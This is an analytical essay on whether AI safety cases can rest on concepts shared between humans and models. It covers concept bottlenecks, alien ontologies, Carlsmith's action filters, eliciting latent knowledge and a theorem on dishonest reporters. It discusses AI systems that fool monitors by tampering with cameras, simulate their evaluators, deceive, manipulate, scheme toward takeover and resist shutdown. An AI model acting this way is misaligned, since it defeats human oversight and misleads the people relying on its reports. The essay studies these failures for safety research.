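In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) built a safety argument on a concept-based network that classifies traffic signs for a self-driving car. The car hands control back to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign. The researchers described the 43 kinds of sign in their dataset using 43 yes-or-no concepts for colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. A roadwork sign, for instance, is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol.

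For an ordinary network, the safety requirements could cover only how reliably it must detect roadwork signs and how often it may mistake other signs for them. With the bottleneck, the researchers could add a requirement for each of the four concepts. They also proposed rules for the car to check as it drives, such as that every sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape.

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat. Over 50 training runs, the concept networks averaged 97.34% and ordinary networks 99.06%. The researchers also checked whether one of their concept networks based its correct labels on correct concepts. It got both the concepts and the label right for 12,288 test images, and both wrong for 285. It never gave a wrong label when all the concepts were correct, but in 57 cases it gave the right label despite at least one wrong concept. For one sign marking the end of a speed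 limit, it predicted a red border that was not there.

The best concept network misclassified a single roadwork sign as "yield" because it recognised the white background, the red border and the triangle but not the construction symbol. The concept list makes the cause of this error easy to see. However, the proposed driving rules would not have caught it, because a white triangle with a red border and no symbol is a possible sign. They would also have missed a much worse error, in which a network got seven concepts wrong and classified an ice warning as an instruction to keep right, because the blue, round sign with an arrow that it predicted breaks no rule either.

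For the step from concepts to label, this design comes close to guaranteeing absence, since nothing outside the 43 concepts can affect the decision. Costa de Araujo and colleagues also rounded every concept to yes or no, which helps prevent leakage, a problem in which the exact values of probabilities carry information beyond what the concept's name describes. But they acknowledge that the step from image to concepts is still an opaque network, so the guarantee does not cover that step. Traffic signs are also an unusually easy case because people designed them to differ in colour, shape and symbol. The researchers expect pedestrians to be much harder to define, and a concept such as hiding money would be harder still.

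In a language model, a strict bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the concept list lacks, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use a looser design in Steerling-8B, a language model with over 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output, they divide the model's activations h into three parts:

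h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is the contribution of a larger set of unnamed learned concepts, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, researchers can calculate exactly how much each part added to every candidate word's score. The model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

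In this design, though, the three parts add up to the original activations, so the named concepts do not limit what reaches the output. They show how much of it passed through them. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable, and they warn that a concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender. An absence claim could be wrong because of something in u or ε. The named concepts are a further difficulty because the model learned them from labels on documents. A concept of deception learned this way would be active for text about deception, but it might not be active when the model itself deceives.

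### Refusing in new situations

The last claim about the bookkeeping assistant is that it will refuse to help anyone hide money from the auditors, however they ask. A manager might ask it to record a loan as a sale, or to pay a relative's company for work nobody did, and never mention the auditors. If the assistant's concept of hiding money covered only deleting records, it would help with both, however strongly it was motivated to refuse to hide money.

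Taken literally, the claim also includes an absence claim: that no stronger motive in the model would override the refusal. The company could restrict the claim to the kinds of request it has tested and rely on the bank's limit for the rest. It would still have to decide how many other concepts the assistant needs to get this one right. Whether a payment is hidden depends on who is entitled to know about it, which depends on what the owner, the staff and the tax office may fairly expect of one another.

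## Whether all of human value must carry over

To recognise every hidden payment, the bookkeeping assistant would need a list of concepts with no obvious end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, believes that for very powerful systems the list would have to include nearly everything people value. His reasons concern how such systems will represent the world and what happens when they pursue a slightly wrong goal.

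### The argument from alien ontologies

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Reason 33 is that an AI does not think in human concepts, and that its thoughts would translate poorly into ours even if people could read them. He claimed that nobody was on course to solve the problems on the list in time, not that any of them was impossible to solve.

John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), looked for the smallest difference in belief that would explain why Yudkowsky is so much more pessimistic than he is. Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the claim that many different minds will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, and that human concepts are among them. He then worked out what would follow if the hypothesis were false:

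1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals and are far more capable than any human. People will have almost no bargaining power against them, so everything depends on what the systems aim at.
2. The systems' ontologies will be alien, and no faithful and robust translation of human concepts into them will exist.
3. Nobody will therefore be able to give such a system human values, or instructions that it takes as people mean them.
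4. For the same reason, interpretability will find only rough correlations, which will fail in new situations.
5. The systems' ontologies will become more alien as the systems become more capable, so time will not solve the problem.
6. Once a system optimises hard enough, searching very widely for whatever scores highest on its goal, it will reach outcomes where its version of a concept and the human version come apart. People will not survive this.

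Wentworth allows one possible exception. Corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown, might be a simple enough concept to survive translation.

He also admits that the second premise is too simple. More realistically, a translation exists but is extremely long in the system's own terms, so training would have to be very precise to instil it. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant had no concept of a customer, and the nearest equivalent in its ontology was a list of thousands of conditions on patterns of payment. Training that got most of the conditions right might produce a concept that worked for every past invoice but failed for an unusual account. Wentworth's own example is a system whose goal is to keep humans in existence, but which has its own definition of "human". It might replace people with something that met the definition and took fewer resources.

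Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction, and he would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable if so. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 10–20% chance of catastrophe from this source alone. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, most human concepts translate compactly, and all the approaches that the argument rules out become possible again.

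One reader of Wentworth's post objected that a system this alien could not learn from human books. It would have to rebuild science by experiment, which takes time and equipment, and it would know too little about people to manipulate them. If it could learn our physics from books, it could presumably learn our values from them too. This is a good objection to the extreme version of the second premise, but it is weaker against a version in which the system understands human concepts but does not plan in them. Another reader compared such a system to an adult who can follow a four-year-old's explanation of politics in terms of Good people and Evil people but would never use it to run a government.

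Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was milder than reason 33. He would not be surprised if an AI had recognisable thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts tied to action, and the largest in those that depend on facts about the mind using them. But he guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current training methods can reliably point a system in any direction its builders choose, even when a usable translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect those methods to do it either. If they are right, a model could share every human concept and still be unsafe.

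### Why a near miss might be worth nothing

Alien concepts alone would show only that a powerful system's goals miss human values by some margin. To conclude that nothing worthwhile would survive, Yudkowsky also needs value fragility, the claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that optimising hard for slightly wrong values produces a future that is worthless to us. One of his examples is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it might replay a single superb experience until the end of time. Another wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether either has happened. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, but not that this is true of every value. He doesn't object to a future full of beings we could not understand, but thinks that one without human values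 would be dull.

The mind that replays one experience could know exactly what boredom is and still not care about avoiding it. So if human value is fragile, an AI must share all the right concepts and also be motivated by each of them.

The harm from leaving out a value depends on how values combine. Suppose that people value enjoyment, x, and novelty, y, that the two share 100 units of resources, and that the worth of the future is V = √(xy). The best split is 50 units each, which gives V = 50. If a system that optimises only for enjoyment can move just 10 units, the split becomes 60 and 40, and V falls only to about 49. If it can move all 50 of novelty's units, V falls to 0. If worth were instead √x + √y, the same extreme split would lose only 29% of the best possible value. Value is therefore fragile only when optimisation is strong and the values cannot make up for one another.

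Even in the unforgiving case, the match does not have to be exact. A system that gave novelty 1% of the weight (maximising x^0.99 × y^0.01) would leave novelty one unit of resources, and V would be about 10, a fifth of the best. However, the system would have to give that weight to novelty itself, not to something that only resembled novelty in training.

*On the fragility of values* makes a similar point about adding an alien goal to human values. Let U be a complete and correct statement of human values, and let a system maximise U + W, where W is an alien goal that can add at most one unit. The system will never give up more than one unit of U for W, so the future will be good as long as one unit is a small loss. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once they are fully spelled out, and that the fragile step is defining them. An alien ontology would also do its damage at that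 step.

The usual theoretical argument for fragility is that two measures can agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. This would apply to people too, since no two people have exactly the same values, and one person's values change over a lifetime. Either people should also fear each other's values under extreme optimisation, or AI must be different in some relevant way. The obvious candidate is that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another, but nobody has shown how large a difference would justify treating the two cases differently.

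### Rejecting dangerous options

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) responds to a newer version of the argument, from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, accepts for the sake of argument that long-term goals are fragile, and he finds it plausible that current training produces motives built from alien concepts. But he disputes the assumption in Wentworth's first premise that the systems people build will pursue long-term goals of their own as hard as they can.

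Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people could trust to shape the whole future without correction. Carlsmith agrees that current methods cannot build one, but argues that nobody should try to. The standard argument implies that even a sovereign with perfect values would take control of the world, because control would help it realise them. Carlsmith would rather have systems that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

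A motive of this kind applies to actions, not outcomes. The bookkeeping assistant would check whether each payment hides money from the auditors, and refuse to make it if it does. It would not try to minimise the number of hidden payments over the next ten years, a goal that might lead it to lock the owner out of the accounts.

Carlsmith requires such motives to work only on inputs that the system will actually meet and that give it a real chance to do catastrophic harm. On those inputs, the system must either follow its instructions or deviate from them in a way that isn't catastrophic. An assistant that answered a strange request with gibberish would meet this requirement.

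Carlsmith's main analogy is with image classifiers. These networks recognise cats differently from people, since small changes to a photograph that would never fool a person can make them mislabel it. They still label most new photographs correctly, including many unlike those in their training data. Carlsmith suggests that picking out the actions that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions may be a similar task, which a system could do reliably enough with concepts that are not quite ours.

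He also imagines two AIs that behave equally honestly in training. One has the human concept of honesty, while the other has "schmonesty", which differs from it in certain cases. If the first AI is safe partly because it refuses to lie, the second may be safe too, provided the two concepts match wherever a lie would be dangerous. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about far-fetched hypotheticals and both still be trustworthy.

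Carlsmith thinks errors in a concept matter less when it is used in a rule about actions, because the rule works as a filter. Sorting new photographs into cats and non-cats requires a less accurate concept than producing the most cat-like image possible, since a search for the maximum will find any image that the concept scores too highly. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and chooses among the remaining sentences on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest one.

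The reply does not work for a model whose concepts have nothing in common with ours. If "follow the instruction" matched no usable pattern in the model's ontology, the model would have nothing to filter with. Carlsmith's argument requires the model's concept boundary to match ours, but only on a limited set of cases.

### Where the filter could fail

The classifier analogy has a weakness because a system with a goal generates plans and tests them against its own filter, which can expose gaps in the filter, whereas a classifier simply receives photographs. Suppose the filter catches 99.9% of harmful plans and its errors are independent. If the system considers 5,000 harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. If that plan also serves the system's goal best, the system will choose it.

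Carlsmith counts this among the two biggest problems for his approach. Many customers will want AIs that pursue results over months or years, and such a task gives a system reason to look for actions its scruples do not rule out. If it will not lie, it may find a way to gain power without lying. The problem would remain even if its scruples were perfectly human, because there may be honest and even lawful ways to take over. More conceptual overlap would close some gaps, but people would also have to limit what the system can do, for example with the bank's cap on payments. Carlsmith relies heavily on such limits, which work best for systems of intermediate ability.

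The other big problem is how much weight to give the scruples. A large enough gain will override them if they are too weak, but an assistant with overly strong scruples may refuse to pay any invoice that has the slightest chance of being irregular. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake for this reason.

He also concedes that alien motives are harder to predict. Someone who knows a colleague is honest can guess how they will act in a new situation, but nobody has a comparable feel for schmonesty. A change of ontology makes this worse, because the concept of lying that the system learned may no longer identify lies once the system represents the world differently. Alien motives could also give a system a reason to fake good behaviour during testing, and the reply offers no protection against that.

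One reader doubted that training would produce the right kind of filter. The reader argued that, by default, the system would plan mainly to finish the task and treat an order to stop as an obstacle, and that its scruples would only be a layer outside this main planning. Carlsmith himself calls relying on superintelligent systems with alien motives extremely scary, and wants researchers to use earlier, weaker AIs to find an alternative.

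He points out, though, that the fragility argument has no counterpart for rules about actions. Nobody has shown that a slightly different set of rules that produced the same behaviour in training would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. That is a fair criticism of anyone who considers disaster nearly certain. It is less useful to a developer writing a safety case, who has to show that the rules will hold and can't rely on the lack of proof that they will fail.

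### What would count as evidence

Carlsmith complains that pessimists count bad episodes, such as the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney", as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count the rarity of such episodes as evidence that it is easier. Yudkowsky and Soares consider good behaviour weak evidence. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online material for their book, they warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way.

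Both can be partly right. Suppose a model with dangerous motives would behave well in 95% of tests and a model with safe motives in 99%. One bad result then favours dangerous motives by 5 to 1, while one good result favours safe motives by only 1.04 to 1. A hundred good results would favour safe motives by about 60 to 1 if the tests were independent, but they are not independent if the model had nothing to gain from misbehaving in any of them. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay made this objection, noting that an AI that wants only reward would behave well as long as it could not escape control.

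The pessimists would have stronger evidence if a capable model, believing nobody was watching, reasoned that its ideal world was worthless to humans and that it should therefore scheme to take over. Carlsmith knew of no such case in November 2025, and he thinks those who expect one later should explain why none had appeared already. Models had deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for recognisable reasons such as being helpful or completing the task.

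People also disagree about what interpretability has shown. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader saw the features that Anthropic had found in its model Claude Sonnet as close to conclusive evidence against Yudkowsky. One was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, with sensible links to San Francisco and Alcatraz. A researcher who led an OpenAI paper on similar features in GPT-4 replied that people overrate how well anyone can explain them. One neuron in the older model GPT-2 seemed to detect the word "stop" but ignored most uses of it, and turned out to respond to phrases like "don't stop". On this view, evidence for a shared concept has to show that the feature is active whenever the concept applies and only then. Another participant added that features would also have to combine as human concepts do.

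Carlsmith thinks the most useful evidence would come from repeatedly training models on one range of situations and testing them on another, until researchers could predict the results. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith answers that evolution never tested for this, and that anyone who had offered contraception to early humans would soon have learned that they did not value reproduction for its own sake.

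Yudkowsky and Soares expect such tests to miss what matters, because a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid such a large jump by increasing a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, testing it again at its new level, and only then giving it more freedom. At every stage, people would have to be able to tell whether the system had really followed its instructions, which gets harder as its work becomes too complex for them to check.

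## Whether honest answers to a few narrow questions would be enough

People who cannot check an AI system's work may still be able to ask it plain questions about the results. The owner who uses the bookkeeping assistant might not follow how it moved money between forty accounts, but she knows what it means for the money to be in the bank. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes the most developed case that honest answers to such questions could be enough to use even very powerful systems safely. If that case is right, a model needs to share only a modest set of concepts with people, such as cameras, food and being alive, and the rest of its concepts can be alien.

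The hard part is getting honest answers. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a model to report what it knows, including facts hidden from the people asking.

### The vault and the diamond

Suppose an AI system guards a collector's diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and too many mechanisms for the collector to operate herself. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. The collector rates predicted videos, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video she would rate highest.

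A plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that puts a convincing photograph in front of the camera can produce the same video. A powerful enough search may find forms of tampering that nobody would think to look for. The collector could install more cameras, but her security system could then find ways to fool those too, and she would have to keep adding more.

However, the predictor has information that the video lacks. To predict that the screen will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, its calculations must account for the photograph. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter's answer is that the diamond will be gone, the collector can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

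The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, and people could easily spot any tampering it tried. The hope is that a reporter trained on these cases would also answer honestly when the tampering is too clever for people to see.

### Translating knowledge or predicting belief

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while the collector thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the collector's descriptions covers that point.

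The second kind of reporter, the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the predicted video would believe. That belief is correct whenever the person can tell what happened, and the training set contains only such cases. When a theft leaves no visible trace, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. If some of the training labels are wrong, the human simulator has an advantage in training because it reproduces the mistakes.

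Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data that would favour the direct translator. They judged each method by its worst case and rejected it if it failed in any coherent scenario, however unlikely.

One method is to have a person plan the tampering and then label the result, since she knows what she did even if an observer would be fooled. But a reporter could match her labels by simulating an ideal observer who uses human concepts and checks for every trick a human could have thought of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that people do not know.

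AI assistants could teach people more physics, which would shift this limit but not remove it. A network may learn things from data far more easily than people could turn them into science they understand, even with AI help. People might instead adopt the best available model of the world, whatever it contains. But that model might have no variable for "diamond", in which case nobody could use it to label examples about diamonds.

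### What makes a question narrow

Christiano and colleagues aim only for honest answers to narrow questions. A narrow question already makes sense to the person asking it, and its answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening in the world, so the model never has to teach people a new concept. The researchers count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong.

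They work through several cases in which the model's ontology differs from the human one. Suppose a model represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the one she sat on a minute ago. The model should answer yes, although nothing in its ontology stays the same from one moment to the next. To her, the chair looks as it did before because it is the same chair. If somebody had swapped it for a lookalike, the explanation would be different, and "yes, it has just been standing there" would be clearly wrong.

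In another case, people believe flu comes from miasma (bad air), while the model knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the model should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If a poisoner made the same ten guests ill, it should say that there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues would not reject a method for getting this case wrong, because the concept of miasma is too vague. Still, the example shows that translation doesn't require the human theory to be true.

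In both cases the model has to report whether things look normal for the normal reason. A screen that shows healthy people could be showing a recording, actors or machines built to resemble them, but someone would have to arrange any of these deliberately. The answer to a narrow question only has to separate the normal explanation from all the others, which the model may describe as "something you would not understand".

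Each concept has to match the human one in clear cases but can differ in borderline ones. Christiano and colleagues argue that in a good future nobody will be unsure whether people are alive and well, so if the answer is ambiguous, something has already gone wrong. A system can therefore treat "unclear" as "no" and look for a plan that gets a clear "yes".

In the online discussion of ARC's announcement, Charlie Steiner doubted that facts such as "this is the same diamond" are independent of how people think about diamonds. Steiner warned that a system that searches hard enough may find cases where the details of human thinking matter. Steiner accepted the approach for questions that people are competent to judge, but not the assumption that people are competent until something goes wrong. Christiano replied to a similar point in the same discussion that most strange situations can still be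 translated. The translation omits details that look like chance to a person, but it can still be perfectly clear that the diamond stayed where it was. Ajeya Cotra added that a theft by incomprehensible technology is still within scope, since people can understand that the diamond is gone.

### Handing judgement on from day to day

Even perfect answers to narrow questions would not tell anyone whether a plan is good in the long run. The distant future may contain forms of life or ways of living for which people have no concepts yet. Christiano and colleagues' solution is to have people judge only the near future and leave later judgements to their later selves:

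1. The AI considers many possible actions and predicts what tomorrow would be like after each of them. Each of these tomorrows contains a version of the person it serves.
2. She uses narrow questions to choose the version she would most trust to decide for her. If she would miss a meal in one tomorrow and eat normally in another, she would probably choose the second.
3. That version, as the AI predicts her, chooses in the same way among versions of the following day.
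4. After a very long chain of such choices, the AI takes the action that it expects the last person in the chain to prefer.

Each person in the chain only has to judge about a day ahead, using concepts she already has. People learn as they go, so whoever answers a question about alien life may have centuries of other people's thinking to draw on. Anyone in the chain may also hand over to a wiser person or to a machine.

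This seems to require the AI to predict the opinions of people in the distant future, which is impossible in any detail. Christiano and colleagues reply that the AI needs to predict very little about them. Whatever those people value, they will be unhappy if they have lost control of their world. The AI can therefore keep people safe, gain resources and influence for them to use later, and wait for their decisions. A hostile AI seeking power would need the same kind of long-range planning, so an AI working for people should not be at a disadvantage.

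They state four assumptions:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for later humans to work out what is good, and meanwhile provide only the basics by present moral standards. Providing these basics does not get in the way of acquiring resources.
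- The AI can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at least as well as the report itself does.
- The people involved are basically reasonable and can reason about their situation at the same level.

The first assumption is the most vulnerable, because it could fail in a conflict between AI systems even if everyone's AI were honest. The second is partly a moral view, and someone who thinks present suffering is urgent might reject it.

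A small chance of error at each handover could also add up. If each handover had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the chain permanently astray, the chance that it would still be on course after ten years, or about 3,650 handovers, would be under 3%. To keep that chance at 90%, the daily risk would have to be below about 1 in 35,000. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it. Everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and people have always had to trust that this leads somewhere good. But the comparison with ordinary life is weaker if a powerful system is looking for choices that would send the chain astray.

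### Manipulation that narrow questions miss

Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, a woman decides to devote her life to making them. She was fed and unharmed throughout those years, so honest answers to her narrow questions would have reassured her. Christiano and colleagues concede that their approach cannot detect this manipulation. Manipulation may be a form of deception, but here it works through effects on her mind that she doesn't understand, and she can't distinguish those effects from chance by asking narrow questions.

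Their proposed workaround relies on successful manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it, so the AI does not need to recognise manipulation. Suppose the woman could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements, all of which looked equally harmless to her beforehand. In 999 of the resulting futures she thinks a world full of paperclips would be a terrible waste, and in one she is devoted to paperclips. She had no reason to prefer one advertisement to another, so she has no reason to trust the one unusual verdict over the other 999. An AI that acted on her typical verdict would not help her make paperclips.

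But an unusual verdict can be right. Christiano and colleagues point out that people might slowly go mad in most possible mixtures of gases, so staying sane in ordinary air would be the exception. They would therefore let the AI depart from the average when one situation is most like the conditions to which people are adapted. Somebody then has to say which conditions matter for thinking well, and that is not a narrow question. Averaging would also discard an unusual view that a person reached because she heard a good argument few others had heard.

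The proposal also requires the AI to say what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. An AI that cannot follow the marketer's planning in detail may be unable to do this. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even if AIs always answered narrow questions honestly.

It also matters who judges a future. If the people living in it rate it themselves, the paperclip advertisement gets the highest rating. Christiano and colleagues therefore want people in one possible future to evaluate another, so that making people easy to please does not improve a plan's rating. This safeguard can weaken unnoticed if a predicted future is so strange that the evaluators barely understand it, because they may then judge it by whether its inhabitants say they are happy.

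### Whether extending a concept requires human values

A more general objection is that no method could safely extend even a narrow concept to new cases unless it already contained human values. Suppose a method takes a set of easy cases that people have labelled, and always produces a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no and correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. People could then add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. This process could stop only when the reporter answered every case correctly.

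Some of those cases would be so unfamiliar that people would have to decide how to extend the concept, based on what they care about. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event might divide pilots into licensed and unlicensed, and then a very experienced foreign pilot might arrive without a local licence. How they classify her would depend on whether they made the distinction for legal reasons or for safety. The finished reporter would have to make such decisions the way people would want. But its training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear how it could have learned what people value. According to the objection, no method can therefore offer both guarantees.

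A reporter that declined to answer in difficult cases would still face the problem, according to this argument, because it would have to identify which cases were difficult. Suppose a surgical robot turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because it could not live on ordinary food. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm that anybody cares about. The reporter would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds to identify that "the dog is healthy" needs special care here and "the diamond is in the vault" does not.

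The argument's weak point is its assumption that the method succeeds again from every larger set of easy cases. Repeating a procedure cannot create information, so the process can reach every case only if the information needed was available at the start. Otherwise it stops earlier. Defenders of the argument accept this and say it shows how unreasonable the two guarantees are. But a method could be useful even if it extended the concept only as far as the hidden thefts that people worry about.

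The process could also keep improving forever without reaching a difficult case. A program that classifies documents by topic might learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of a document. It would classify new documents correctly in every round without ever learning about a new topic.

Perfect reliability is also too much to expect. Small errors would build up from round to round, as they would along the chain of handovers. A careful user would therefore trust the labels less as they got further from the original examples, and would eventually stop using them.

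Another reply is that a reporter may answer "unclear", and the system would then avoid plans with unclear results, as narrow elicitation already recommends. This works if the reporter treats every unfamiliar change as unclear, but the system would then reject many harmless plans and might lose out to less careful competitors. The mirrored dog is an example of what can happen if the reporter is less strict.

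No one has turned the objection into a proof. It is persuasive against the claim that a method can extend any concept without limit or error, but Christiano and colleagues do not make that claim. Delegation would also help with the dog. A few days after the operation, the owner would see it starving in a world full of dog food, and an AI that had predicted her reaction would have counted that reaction against the plan. The scheme requires the harm to show up eventually in terms that people already understand, and the paperclip advertisement is dangerous because its harm might never show up that way.

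### The impossibility theorem

The objection concerns how far a concept can extend. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a result about a different problem, the choice between an honest reporter and one that predicts its evaluator. The result holds even if the model and the people have exactly the same concepts.

They describe the model's environment as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables include the model's answer and its reward. Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about these, but they also want to ask whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the developers nor the model observes it, so the reward cannot depend directly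 on it.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. A football referee misled by a linesman can give an honest decision that is not truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a model that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the truth. Rewarding correct answers would then reward honesty, provided the evaluator could always tell which answers were correct.

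The theorem covers evaluators who cannot. Friedl and colleagues call a model robustly capable in a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them. A training strategy is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem then states:

Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If a training strategy selects models only for robust capability in training, it may produce a model that simulates the evaluator rather than one that answers honestly.

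To see why, suppose the weather developers judge that the sun was shining whenever a day was warm and dry. They train the model in an inland region where this rule is always right. On the coast, some warm, dry days are foggy, and the model could tell this from the wind. The proof compares two goals that the model might have learned:

- U: give the answer that is most probably true.
- Ũ: give the answer that the evaluator would consider true.

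1. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. A model that pursues Ũ perfectly everywhere therefore also does perfectly by U in training, and is robustly capable there.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between such models, so it may produce this one.
4. On a foggy day at the coast, this model works out that there is fog and answers that the sun was shining, because the developers would think so. That answer is dishonest.

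If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model simulates the evaluator, because an honest model would lose reward whenever the evaluator was wrong.

According to the theorem, no strategy can guarantee an honest model if it judges models only by their behaviour in training and is indifferent between those that do equally well. The theorem does not establish how likely a dishonest model is, and it would hold whether such models appeared once in a million training runs or in nearly all of them. It also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, from which step 3 follows almost by definition. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and a developer who knew that a method favoured honest models could reject the assumption.

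Such a developer would need evidence, but tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a system able to draw finer distinctions than its examiner can behave exactly like one that cannot. Within the scope of that result, good test performance can show that a system draws certain distinctions, but not that it draws no others. A weather model that passed every test the developers could mark might still contain information about the fog.

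*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and makes the model's behaviour depend on that quality, so that users can later ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. When a better evaluator corrects a worse one, training rewards the model for separating the truth from one evaluator's beliefs. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so a model that had learned to satisfy the best evaluator available would score just as well as one that had learned to satisfy an ideal evaluator. The theorem still applies if training does not favour one of these models over the other.

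### Choosing between reporters by their internals

Developers could also choose between models by how they work inside. The theorem does not rule this out, and Friedl and colleagues suggest further research on using interpretability to provide feedback. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that information beyond behaviour seems necessary. They looked for an internal feature that would count against the human simulator, again judging by the worst case.

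A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator over the human simulator only if the predictor's ontology is close enough to people's. The penalty seemed promising because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret what they see, whereas a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. But the translator grows as the predictor's ontology gets further from people's, and the simulator doesn't. If the predictor represents the world as objects, "diamond" may be easy to find. If it represents the world as atoms or fields, the translation is longer, and beyond some point the human simulator is simpler, so the penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

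Even a small vocabulary shared between humans and a model depends to some extent on the rest of the model's ontology, because the translation between its concepts and ours must be short enough for training to select it.

A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, since looking up an answer in a huge predictor may take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues also considered favouring reporters that read the early stages of the predictor's calculation, reasoning that the predictor has to calculate what happens to the diamond before it calculates what the camera shows. In their counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, and only then decides whether to steal it. The collector's belief is therefore settled before the diamond's fate, so a reporter trained to answer early could report that the diamond is safe.

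None of these penalties worked in every case, but the team did not conclude that the problem is insoluble. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50%. A developer who can examine a particular model may not need one, because only that model's way of representing the diamond matters.

As with any alarm, the developer would need a readable concept whose boundary matches the human one, though here the two need to match only in clear cases. The predictor should also use that concept. Christiano and colleagues say one sign that a model "knows" a fact is an internal feature that reliably tracks the fact and thereby improves the model's predictions.

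The readable concept must also be a belief about the diamond. *Two challenges for ELK* points out that a model's beliefs are hard to tell apart from its other representations. The vault's predictor might represent both where the diamond will be and where the collector will think it is, and a probe trained on easy cases could find either, because the two agree in every easy case. Researchers could try changing each representation and seeing what else changes. Changing the predictor's belief about where the diamond is should also change its forecast of what the thief can sell next week. Changing only its representation of what the collector thinks should change its forecast of her behaviour, but not of what is in the thief's bag.

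## Deception, harm and oversight examined one by one

Developers who hope that a few shared concepts will be enough to support safety claims usually include deception, harm and oversight among them. All three are harder to specify than "diamond" or "in the vault" because people define them in terms of other concepts. A model that lacks one of those other concepts, or draws its boundary in a different place, will also get the concept that depends on it wrong.

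### What deception is made of

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver also believes to be false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, starts from this definition and points out that deception does not require a lie. Much AI research defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but deception can occur without any statement. A speaker can also lie in this sense without intending to deceive anyone or causing a false belief.

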